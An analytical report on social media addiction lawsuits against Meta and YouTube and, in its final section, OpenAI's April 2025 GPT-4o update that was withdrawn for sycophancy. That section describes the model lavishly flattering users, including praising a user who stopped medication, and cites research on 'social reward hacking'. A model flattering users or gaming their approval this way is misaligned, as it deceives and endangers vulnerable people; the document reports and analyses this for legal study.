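The companies' main legal defense was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability as publishers of content supplied by others. Under it, someone harmed by a post generally cannot sue the platform for carrying it. Meta argued that the disputed features only delivered posts. On this view, infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to watch more content.

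In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl rejected the argument and denied the companies' requests to end the case without a trial. She had distinguished design from content since 2023. Under that distinction, a plaintiff can recover for harm from a feature that affects how she uses the platform, "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed," but not for harm from what other users posted. Courts have refused to grant immunity merely because the injury would not have happened without someone else's content. A feature that drives a person to keep watching can itself be a cause of harm.

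Kuhl then left the jury to decide whether the features or the posts had actually harmed K.G.M. She pointed to K.G.M.'s testimony that infinite scroll had harmed her and that autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and to the opinion of an expert witness, Dr. Bagot, that such features can cause this kind of injury. Kuhl needed to find only that the facts were in dispute, and she agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex."

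The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects how they arrange other people's posts, because arranging them is a form of expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of what to print. Kuhl answered that endless scrolling is unlike an editor's choice because the alleged harm does not depend on what the user sees.

Kuhl's line is harder to apply to likes. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a California law against displaying like counts regulated the platforms' speech. Kuhl distinguished that case because the plaintiffs before her blamed notifications that allegedly manipulated how long they spent on the apps, not the display of like counts. But K.G.M. told the jury about checking her like counts at school. After the trial, Meta argued that her addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP.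 A like is both a message from another user and part of a reward system the company designed, and testimony about craving likes does not separate the two.

Another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected Section 230 protection on different grounds in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's algorithm showed her videos of a self-asphyxiation challenge that she had not searched for. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so the statute did not protect them. *Beyond the warning label* (Garcia, 2026) treats the two courts as having reached the same conclusion, but their reasoning has different consequences. Treating a recommendation as the company's own speech defeats a Section 230 defense but invites a First Amendment defense, whereas Kuhl's approach is meant to avoid both.

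Chatbots don't fit neatly into either approach. A chatbot generates its own replies, so its maker can hardly attribute them to other users. But a plaintiff who blames a chatbot's flattery is complaining about the words themselves, so they could not easily argue, as K.G.M. did, that the harm arose regardless of the content.

### What the jurors heard

Some of the most quoted evidence came from Meta's own files. One document said that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens." According to another memo, 11-year-olds returned to Instagram at four times the rate for rival apps. Meta later used the same kind of measure, a return rate, to choose between versions of its chatbots. The memo proves that people at Meta knew children below the minimum age were using Instagram and that the app retained them unusually well, but not that anyone knew the use was hurting them.

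Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered an innocent explanation for such numbers. He testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. Lanier asked him whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, according to DRG News (2026), adding that he did not think it applied. Both men had a point, since people return often to good products and to addictive ones.

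The defense focused on K.G.M.'s life outside the apps. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never documented social media as a factor in her problems. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt also told jurors that scientists disagree about social media addiction. YouTube denied being a social media service. The scientific dispute matters to knowledge as well as causation, because it is harder to say that a company should have known of a condition whose existence researchers still debate. Merck had a similar argument about Vioxx while the cause of the extra heart attacks was unclear.

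### The seven questions

The jury received the case on March 13 and returned its verdict on March 25, after more than 40 hours of deliberation. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contains seven questions. The first two are whether Meta was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five, on failure to warn, are whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was dangerous to minors, whether it knew or should have known that users would not realize this, whether it failed to warn adequately, whether a reasonable platform company would have warned, and whether the failure to warn was a substantial factor in the harm. The court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube has the same questions. The jury answered yes to all seven for both companies.

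On both forms, the jury answered yes to the first question, finding each company negligent in designing or operating its platform. Secondary accounts disagree on this point, and a case summary by Exlitem wrongly states that the jury found only a failure to warn. Because the question joined design with operation, a juror might have been thinking of how Meta ran Instagram, for example by failing to keep out children under 13. But the plaintiff tried the case on design features, and Kuhl later upheld the verdict on that basis. The forms have no separate questions about infinite scroll, autoplay or any other feature, so they don't show which one the jury thought negligent.

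The jury considered only negligence claims, so it did not have to decide whether an app is a product at all. It also did not decide whether Instagram and YouTube are defective products in the strict liability sense, although Michigan Public's report described the verdict that way.

The companies had argued before trial that no warning would have helped. K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service. But her expert thought warnings should be large and prominently placed, and her mother testified that she had learned of the dangers from a television program long after her daughter began using the apps. She said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. A warning on a product that children use may therefore work by reaching a parent.

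The jurors voted ten to two on negligent design, foreseeability and harm, and nine to three on damages and how to divide them, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). A California civil verdict needs only nine votes. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. A separate *Verdict Form* on damages listed only those two companies and required their shares to add up to 100 percent. The percentages therefore compare Meta with YouTube and do not measure how much of K.G.M.'s suffering came from social media and how much from her home, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause or even the largest.

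After a short second phase, the jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, bringing their totals to $4.2 million and $1.8 million. Lanier had shown jurors a jar of M&Ms in which each candy stood for a billion dollars of the companies' worth. He said afterward that he had expected a larger award.

### From "should have known" to malice

The third question on each form was whether the company knew or should have known of the danger. Because the question covered both actual and constructive knowledge, a yes would be consistent with executives having read the evidence or with the company never having looked for it. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reported that the companies "knew," but this answer does not establish that they did.

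On the damages form, jurors also found by clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" in the conduct that made it liable. Section 3294 does not allow punitive damages for constructive knowledge alone, so jurors who followed the law must have concluded that people at both companies actually knew of the danger or deliberately hid something they knew. The form does not show which. The Washington Times reported that jurors found malice, oppression and fraud, but the form required only one of the three.

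The jury's evidence for this step included documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep young users. Such documents help meet the requirement that someone with real authority take part in the wrong. The users' age also matters, because a company's decision to press ahead is harder to excuse when it knows that many of the people at risk are children.

Still, wanting to keep young users is a commercial aim and does not by itself show conscious disregard, which requires knowledge of probable harm. In his closing argument, Lanier said internal documents showed that top officials at both companies were aware of the harm. Garcia, an injury lawyer, likewise writes that internal research showed Meta knew its platforms were damaging teenage girls' mental health, and that it went on optimizing for engagement. If that is accurate, Meta's own research is the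 most damaging evidence against the company, because it shows the knowledge of harm that the return rates do not.

The public evidence against YouTube is thinner. The documents that Michigan Public quoted were all Meta's. When Kuhl reviewed the punitive damages in June, she found substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram with "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety. She wrote that YouTube had put its profits ahead of safety concerns. Both passages appear in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a firm that represented K.G.M. Her wording about YouTube implies that the company knew of the concerns, but it is further from the statute's language, and YouTube's lawyers have reason to raise that difference on appeal.

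### The June ruling and the appeals

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to replace the verdict with a judgment in their favor or order a new trial. She refused both on June 9 in a 26-page ruling, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, including addiction, regardless of the content K.G.M. viewed or shared. She wrote that YouTube had used features that would maximize engagement "to the point of creating addiction." She also found that Meta had never adequately warned young users about the features, and she noted that she had already rejected the Section 230 and First Amendment arguments several times.

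Substantial evidence requires only that reasonable jurors could have reached the finding, so a judge can conclude that the standard was met without being convinced that social media addiction exists or that K.G.M. had it.

Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13. Their lawyers would present their arguments in later filings, according to So (2026), in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*. Meta had already said that the plaintiffs' theory was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, named two other possible grounds for appeal in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*: that product liability law developed around physical products and injuries, and that causation was not cleanly proved for someone with earlier trauma.

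Appeal judges will review the causation argument under the same standard, which is deferential to the jury. The Section 230 and First Amendment arguments are a greater threat to the verdict because they raise questions of law, which appeal judges decide for themselves. If the judges reject the distinction between design and content, K.G.M. could lose her award no matter how damaging the internal documents are.

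Even if the award survives, the jury's findings concern one woman's use of two apps. They do not bind juries in other cases or establish scientifically that infinite scroll causes depression. But the trial showed that a claim about engagement features can get past Section 230 in at least one court and persuade ten of twelve jurors, which is useful in negotiations. Six million dollars is trivial to Meta or Google, but 3,000 awards of that size would total $18 billion.

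### The next plaintiffs

Not all the other cases will be worth that much. R.K.C., a minor from Florida, was due to go to trial in July. He settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection. Meta's lawyers contended that he had opened his accounts about six months before suing and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. Jessica Nall, a technology litigator, explained in the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) that it is hard to blame an addictive feature with so little use, and that a plaintiff who blames harmful posts instead runs into Section 230. The design theory works best for people who used an app heavily. Goldman, in the same article, put little weight on either K.G.M.'s win or R.K.C.'s withdrawal until the appeals courts rule.

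A third test plaintiff, P. M-Y., withdrew in August, as Insurance Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026) reported. Kuhl combined the cases of the two who remained, minors S.J. and K.D.B., over the defendants' objection that the plaintiffs' histories were too different. Jury selection began on October 28 with Meta and Snap as defendants, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). At that point, K.G.M.'s case was still the only one in the proceeding to have reached a verdict. Kuhl has scheduled further trials for March and August 2027.

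Later juries may see more of Meta's files than the first one did. In the states' case against Meta, a federal judge upheld most of the company's privilege claims but rejected one over a workplace chat. Meta's lawyer then told Judge Kuhl that the company was reexamining its claims, starting with documents on the plaintiffs' exhibit list for October, and would hand over any it no longer considered privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026).

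## New Mexico v. Meta and the multistate settlement: consumer protection law applied to design

On March 24, 2026, the day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued on the state's behalf in December 2023, under its Unfair Practices Act and the law of public nuisance. Unlike K.G.M., who had to convince jurors that Instagram had harmed her, the state could win its first trial without tracing any one child's depression to an app.

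### Proving a practice instead of an injury

An unfair practices statute governs how a business treats its customers, so a state suing under one must prove what the company said, omitted or did. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury trial covered the risks on Meta's platforms and whether the company's statements and omissions misrepresented them. Judge Bryan Biedscheid reserved most of the evidence about statewide harm for a second trial, which he would decide without a jury.

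Private customers can also recover money without proving a loss. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI-Civil 13-25 Appendix* (2022), a sample set of jury instructions, uses the example of a couple suing a car dealer under the Act. If they prove a violation but no loss, the judge must still award them $100. On the sample verdict form, jurors decide whether the dealer violated the Act and, separately, whether the violation was willful.

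WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reported that the Santa Fe jury considered two kinds of violation. One was making false or misleading statements. The Act requires that a business make such a statement knowingly, but New Mexico courts accept constructive knowledge, meaning that the business would have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence. The other was an "unconscionable" trade practice, here meaning one that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. A company could describe its app accurately and still break this part of the law by building the app around a weakness in its youngest users, which is close to the ordinary meaning of exploitation.

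The state can collect up to $5,000 for each willful violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children* (2026). A careless violation can still justify a court order, but not this penalty.

In his closing argument, Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told jurors that the state had to prove the company "intentionally lied about its intentions," and that its work on safety showed the opposite (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*). The argument was a reasonable answer to the charge of willful deception, but it was weaker against the unconscionable practice claim, which does not depend on a lie.

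### What the jurors heard about internal warnings

New Mexico compared Meta's public assurances about teen safety with the company's internal research, much of which the state argued Meta had kept secret. The federal government had used the same method against the cigarette companies.

Arturo Bejar, who ran a user protection team at Meta until 2015 and later advised Instagram on well-being, testified that the product is very good at matching people with their interests, and that if a man's interest was little girls, it would be good at finding him little girls. Damon McCoy, an expert on platform safety systems, told jurors that people inside Meta regarded autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "dark patterns and addictive-like designs." He and Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, discussed a 2018 internal report on such features. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation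 algorithms, said Meta commonly relied on very short experiments but could have measured what users valued over the long run.

Biedscheid's later ruling, which drew on both trials, cites more of Meta's own documents:

- In June 2019, an internal test found that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers," adults who approach children for sexual purposes, were teenagers.
- In May 2020, a presentation on adolescent development described teenagers as "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward. It also linked fewer notifications to less time spent on the app.
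- In October 2020, an employee wrote in a chat that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the adult-minor connections that broke Meta's rules.
- In August 2022, a study found that 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behavior associated with problematic use.

These documents are better evidence of knowledge than the return rates in K.G.M.'s case because they record dangers, not just popularity. The 18.3 percent figure refers to behavior associated with problematic use, not to diagnoses, and it does not show what caused that behavior.

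A Meta spokesperson accused the state of "cherry picking select documents," a complaint cigarette companies had made before. Linda Singer, a lawyer for New Mexico, argued that the safety problems "weren't mistakes" but resulted from a philosophy that put growth and engagement ahead of children. After one day of deliberation, the jury found that Meta had willfully committed both kinds of violation.

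### How 37,500 users became $375 million

The jury counted 37,500 violations of each kind and set the maximum penalty for every one:

37,500 violations × 2 counts × $5,000 = $375 million

Biedscheid had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The count therefore depended on whether an honest warning would have kept a teenager off Instagram, whether or not the teenager came to harm there. It left out a teenager who suffered badly but would have joined anyway.

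New Mexico had asked for more than $2 billion. Its lawyers based this on the number of teenagers who used the platform each month, which Dinzeo and colleagues put at 208,700 and KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) at 207,800. They treated each teenager as one violation on each count, which at $5,000 per violation comes to about $2.08 billion. The jury also used $5,000 per violation, but it counted only 37,500 teenagers, about 18 percent of the state's number. According to Quartz, one juror said this was the panel's estimate of how many teenagers may have been affected.

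Under this method, the penalty depends more on the size of the audience than on how badly anyone was hurt. If a chatbot had ten million users in a state with the same law, and a jury found that the company had willfully misled 1 percent of them, the maximum penalty on a single count would be $500 million.

The jury found willful violations of a consumer protection law, and the instruction on that law focused on what Meta had represented to adolescents. NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* describes the verdict more broadly, reporting that the jurors determined Meta "knowingly harmed children's mental health."

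### Public nuisance, with and without knowledge

Biedscheid ruled on the nuisance claim on August 6, 2026. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public, and typical cases involve smoke, sewage or a blocked road. He adopted a comparison Meta had proposed between its platforms and a factory that pollutes the air. The posts and advertisements were the factory's product, and the pollution was psychological harm and sexual exploitation, which spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

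New Mexico recognizes nuisance under both a statute and the common law, which judges have developed case by case. The statute applies to someone who creates a nuisance "knowingly" and without lawful authority, while the common law requires neither knowledge nor a lack of lawful authority. Biedscheid found that Meta had committed both kinds of nuisance.

He wrote that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement," including in ways that harm teenagers. That wording leaves some doubt about whether Meta also knew it was doing harm. His detailed findings support the view that it did, since they include the 2020 presentation on teenagers' vulnerability and testimony that Meta was aware of addiction as a concern. Even if an appeals court found this evidence too weak, the order could probably survive on the common law claim, because both versions of the claim allow a court to order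 a defendant to abate, or clean up, the nuisance.

Biedscheid also treated the 75,000 violations the jury found as support for his conclusion that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, although he said the other evidence would have been enough.

On causation, Biedscheid relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one mental health concern, the share was 21 percent. Meta's experts replied that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes these harms. Biedscheid thought their approach was too restrictive because it left out much of the relevant evidence.

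Ward's estimate shows why a state can prove causation more easily than an individual can. If social media caused the condition in 21 percent of the affected children, it probably did not cause it in a child picked at random from that group. That child would lose an ordinary injury suit if the percentage were the only evidence. A state complaining of harm to a whole population can rely on the percentage. However, the estimate covers all social media, not just Meta's apps. Biedscheid held that a company can be liable for a nuisance that others helped create, but he reduced the payment to reflect Meta's market share.

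Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, with $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and assessment, and the rest for prevention, referrals and administration. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year program, but he allowed only five years because a longer program would pay for harms that do not yet exist.

Meta owes New Mexico $942 million, including the jury's penalties, or about six days of its 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion. The company said it had been transparent about the difficulty of removing "bad actors and harmful content," that the state's claims misrepresented the facts, and that it would appeal. It had already promised to appeal the jury's verdict. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period for the ordered changes will pause during the appeals.

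### Features the judge would not touch

The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state avoided Section 230 by suing Meta over its own conduct rather than as the publisher of users' posts. Judge Biedscheid agreed that the claim concerned design, but he became more cautious when deciding what Meta must change.

The judge wrote that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms directly affect how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. He also worried that an order would handicap Meta while its competitors, which were not parties to the case, kept the same features. He ordered no changes to any of the three. The state had described the algorithm redesign it wanted only in vague terms.

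Biedscheid therefore treated infinite scroll as design when he decided liability, but as close to content when he decided the remedy. Meta's lawyers will probably quote the second view against the first on appeal. Biedscheid thought like counts and push notifications had the least to do with content, and he restricted both for minors. His view of like counts is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's holding that a ban on displaying them regulated speech.

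The ruling also covers Meta's chatbots. Biedscheid noted Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed, even though Meta had presented considerable evidence that teenagers often get around its age checks. He called misuse by teenagers and others "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected." Meta must prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized exchanges with its chatbots, and adults from using them to simulate such exchanges with minors. A chatbot maker that has seen users evade one safeguard will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee them evading another.

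### The multistate settlement

Less than three weeks later, Meta settled with nearly every other state. Twenty-nine states had sued it in federal court in October 2023. The first four (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), they alleged that Meta had designed its apps to be addictive to children and hidden the risks it knew about. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 in violation of federal law. Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, but the parties settled on August 26, in the trial's second week.

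Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, according to *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Other accounts give slightly lower totals. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports a maximum of $17.2 billion, based on the settlement's exhibits. Ortutay and colleagues count 48 participating states, all except New Mexico and Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms were too weak. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

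The settlement reaches many of the same features as the New Mexico order, with some differences.

| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Finding of public nuisance after a trial | Agreement between the parties |
| Time limit for minors | 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day by default, plus an overnight block; a parent can lift the daily limit |
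| Push notifications to minors | Off overnight and during school hours, with exceptions | Off during weekday school hours |
| Like counts for minors | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Oversight | Meta reports to the court twice a year | An independent auditor |

The auditor will assess whether Meta has put the safety features in place and how well they work. Biedscheid had refused New Mexico's request for a monitor because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure. If the auditor reports that a safeguard is failing, Meta would struggle to claim later that it did not know.

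The states will receive about 30 percent of the money, some $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and together pay the same amount. Meta said it wanted to give the rest of the industry a reason to follow. But neither competitor was a party to the agreement, so the states can count on only about $12 billion to $13 billion.

### Approved, but not a finding of liability

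Some announcements, including the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), described the deal as proposed and subject to court approval. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, entering a final judgment after a hearing, as MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reported.

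The Daily Journal reported that she worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them. She also questioned whether the payments tied to YouTube and TikTok would ever come due. The lawyers answered that states were suing those companies or considering laws that could impose similar requirements. She still decided not to prolong the litigation "for a tweak."

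Her approval does not mean that she found the states' accusations true, because the legal test is whether an agreement is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with law and public policy, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The motion also records Meta's position that its actions were "reasonable and lawful at all times." The settlement amount is also poor evidence of what the company knew. Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that the four states at trial had sought roughly $200 billion. Meta had reason to pay a fraction of that to remove the risk, even if it expected to win.

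For states that later sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, the New Mexico case is therefore the more useful precedent on knowledge, although it does not bind other states' courts and Meta may still get it overturned. The settlement is more useful as a list of design changes that a large company has accepted. Kopp (2026) argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* that even this list has a large gap, because Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers and design that captures attention is "the business model working as intended." Neither the settlement's main terms nor Biedscheid's order prohibits Meta from optimizing for engagement.

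## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what OpenAI knew and when

In April 2025, eleven months before the verdicts against Meta, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT. That month it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two explanations that week. In November, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

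These accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on whether anyone at OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before the release, which is legally important.

### The version called HH

OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that the hiring was controversial inside the company. By April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI, and Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update.

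OpenAI had an early warning in March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a series of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said on the record that the emails had alerted the company to "this new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

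Engineers meanwhile built many versions of GPT-4o. They took the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety and compared them in an A/B test on a small number of users. Staff called the winner HH. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the employees nor OpenAI said how large the difference was. OpenAI has confirmed that the test users liked the model, but when it explained the launch, it did not mention whether they came back daily.

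Before release, HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check," in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. An unnamed member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

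OpenAI gave a milder account. It wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy in its own channel and gave a vaguer comment to whoever approved the launch.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality." Users complained almost immediately. Four former chief technologists of US government agencies collected examples in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). In one, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. In another, a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was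 proud of them for "speaking your truth."

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Two explanations and an older version

OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous." The post did not mention the testers. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called it "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second post, published on May 2, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

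In the second post, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded more simply that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

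The post also contains admissions that a plaintiff could quote. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while," but none of the company's pre-launch checks tracked it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of those checks. OpenAI had weighed the testers' doubts against the good test results and launched because users liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call." It promised that problems with a model's behavior could block future launches even when A/B tests looked good.

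The withdrawal did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March whose behavior it described as more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

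GG may matter more than HH in the suits that rely on this episode, because the public used HH for only about four days. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. It described people using the chatbot for many hours a day through the spring and summer. A plaintiff who fell ill in June cannot blame HH directly, but can argue that OpenAI had learned from HH what to look for in GG, the version it kept.

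### The study with MIT

OpenAI had already studied how ChatGPT affects its users' emotions. In the autumn of 2024 it worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomized trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

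People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. People were randomly assigned to each version, so the design probably caused the difference. However, the engaging voice did not make people more dependent. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those with text.

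The amount of use was more worrying. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialized less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But they chose how long to spend, so the trial cannot show that the extra time caused these outcomes. People who are growing lonelier may talk to a chatbot more. The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was −0.22, so usage accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that change between people.

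Like the Vioxx trial that lacked a placebo, this trial had no comparison group, in this case people who went without a chatbot. Participants were slightly less lonely overall after four weeks, so the season or the holidays could explain the change. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial included nobody who used ChatGPT for hours a day like the people in the Times's cases.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than three million real conversations, so that no person had to read them. The classifiers looked for signs such as loneliness, pet names and requests for emotional support. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Even among those heavy users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs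 appeared regularly in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something in those people's lives had encouraged this.

Phang and colleagues warned that because emotional use is concentrated in a small group, its effects "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform." The A/B test of HH was a sample of that kind, and OpenAI judged it on aggregate measures. The researchers also described "social reward hacking," in which a chatbot exploits social cues to win better ratings from users, and gave sycophancy as an example. So OpenAI's own researchers had identified both the failure and the reason an ordinary test might miss it. This is strong evidence that the risk was knowable in April 2025, though it does not prove that anyone connected the research with HH.

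### The October estimates

At the time of the update, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. On October 27, OpenAI published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people in the table assume 800 million weekly users, the figure the Times reported. The last column gives clinicians' ratings of answers to deliberately difficult conversations.

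| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages | Reduction in undesired answers, new GPT-5 model against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 42% |

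The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added. Such rare events are also hard to count. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99 percent of the time. In a million people, the test will find 99 of the 100 who have it, but will also flag about 10,000 who do not. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives and that its estimates might change materially.

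The estimates also do not show what ChatGPT caused, because some people in any population of 800 million are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and OpenAI gave no comparison with people who do not use a chatbot. They describe the autumn, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they are weak evidence about April.

They matter legally because they show what OpenAI knew afterward. From October 2025, OpenAI had its own estimate that a very large number of vulnerable people were using the product each week, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The last column also suggests that a less harmful design was feasible by October, which a plaintiff claiming a design defect would want to show, although it does not prove that OpenAI could have built one in April.

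### A testing failure or a known risk

Much of this record fits a testing failure that OpenAI corrected quickly. HH had passed the safety evaluations, which concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes questions. Users liked it, and the testers objected because of a feeling they could not measure. Once complaints arrived, OpenAI withdrew the model within days, published an unusually frank account and changed its launch rules. Merck, by contrast, sold Vioxx for more than four years after the first worrying clinical trial. If OpenAI had meant to profit from flattery, it would have had little reason to withdraw the model so fast.

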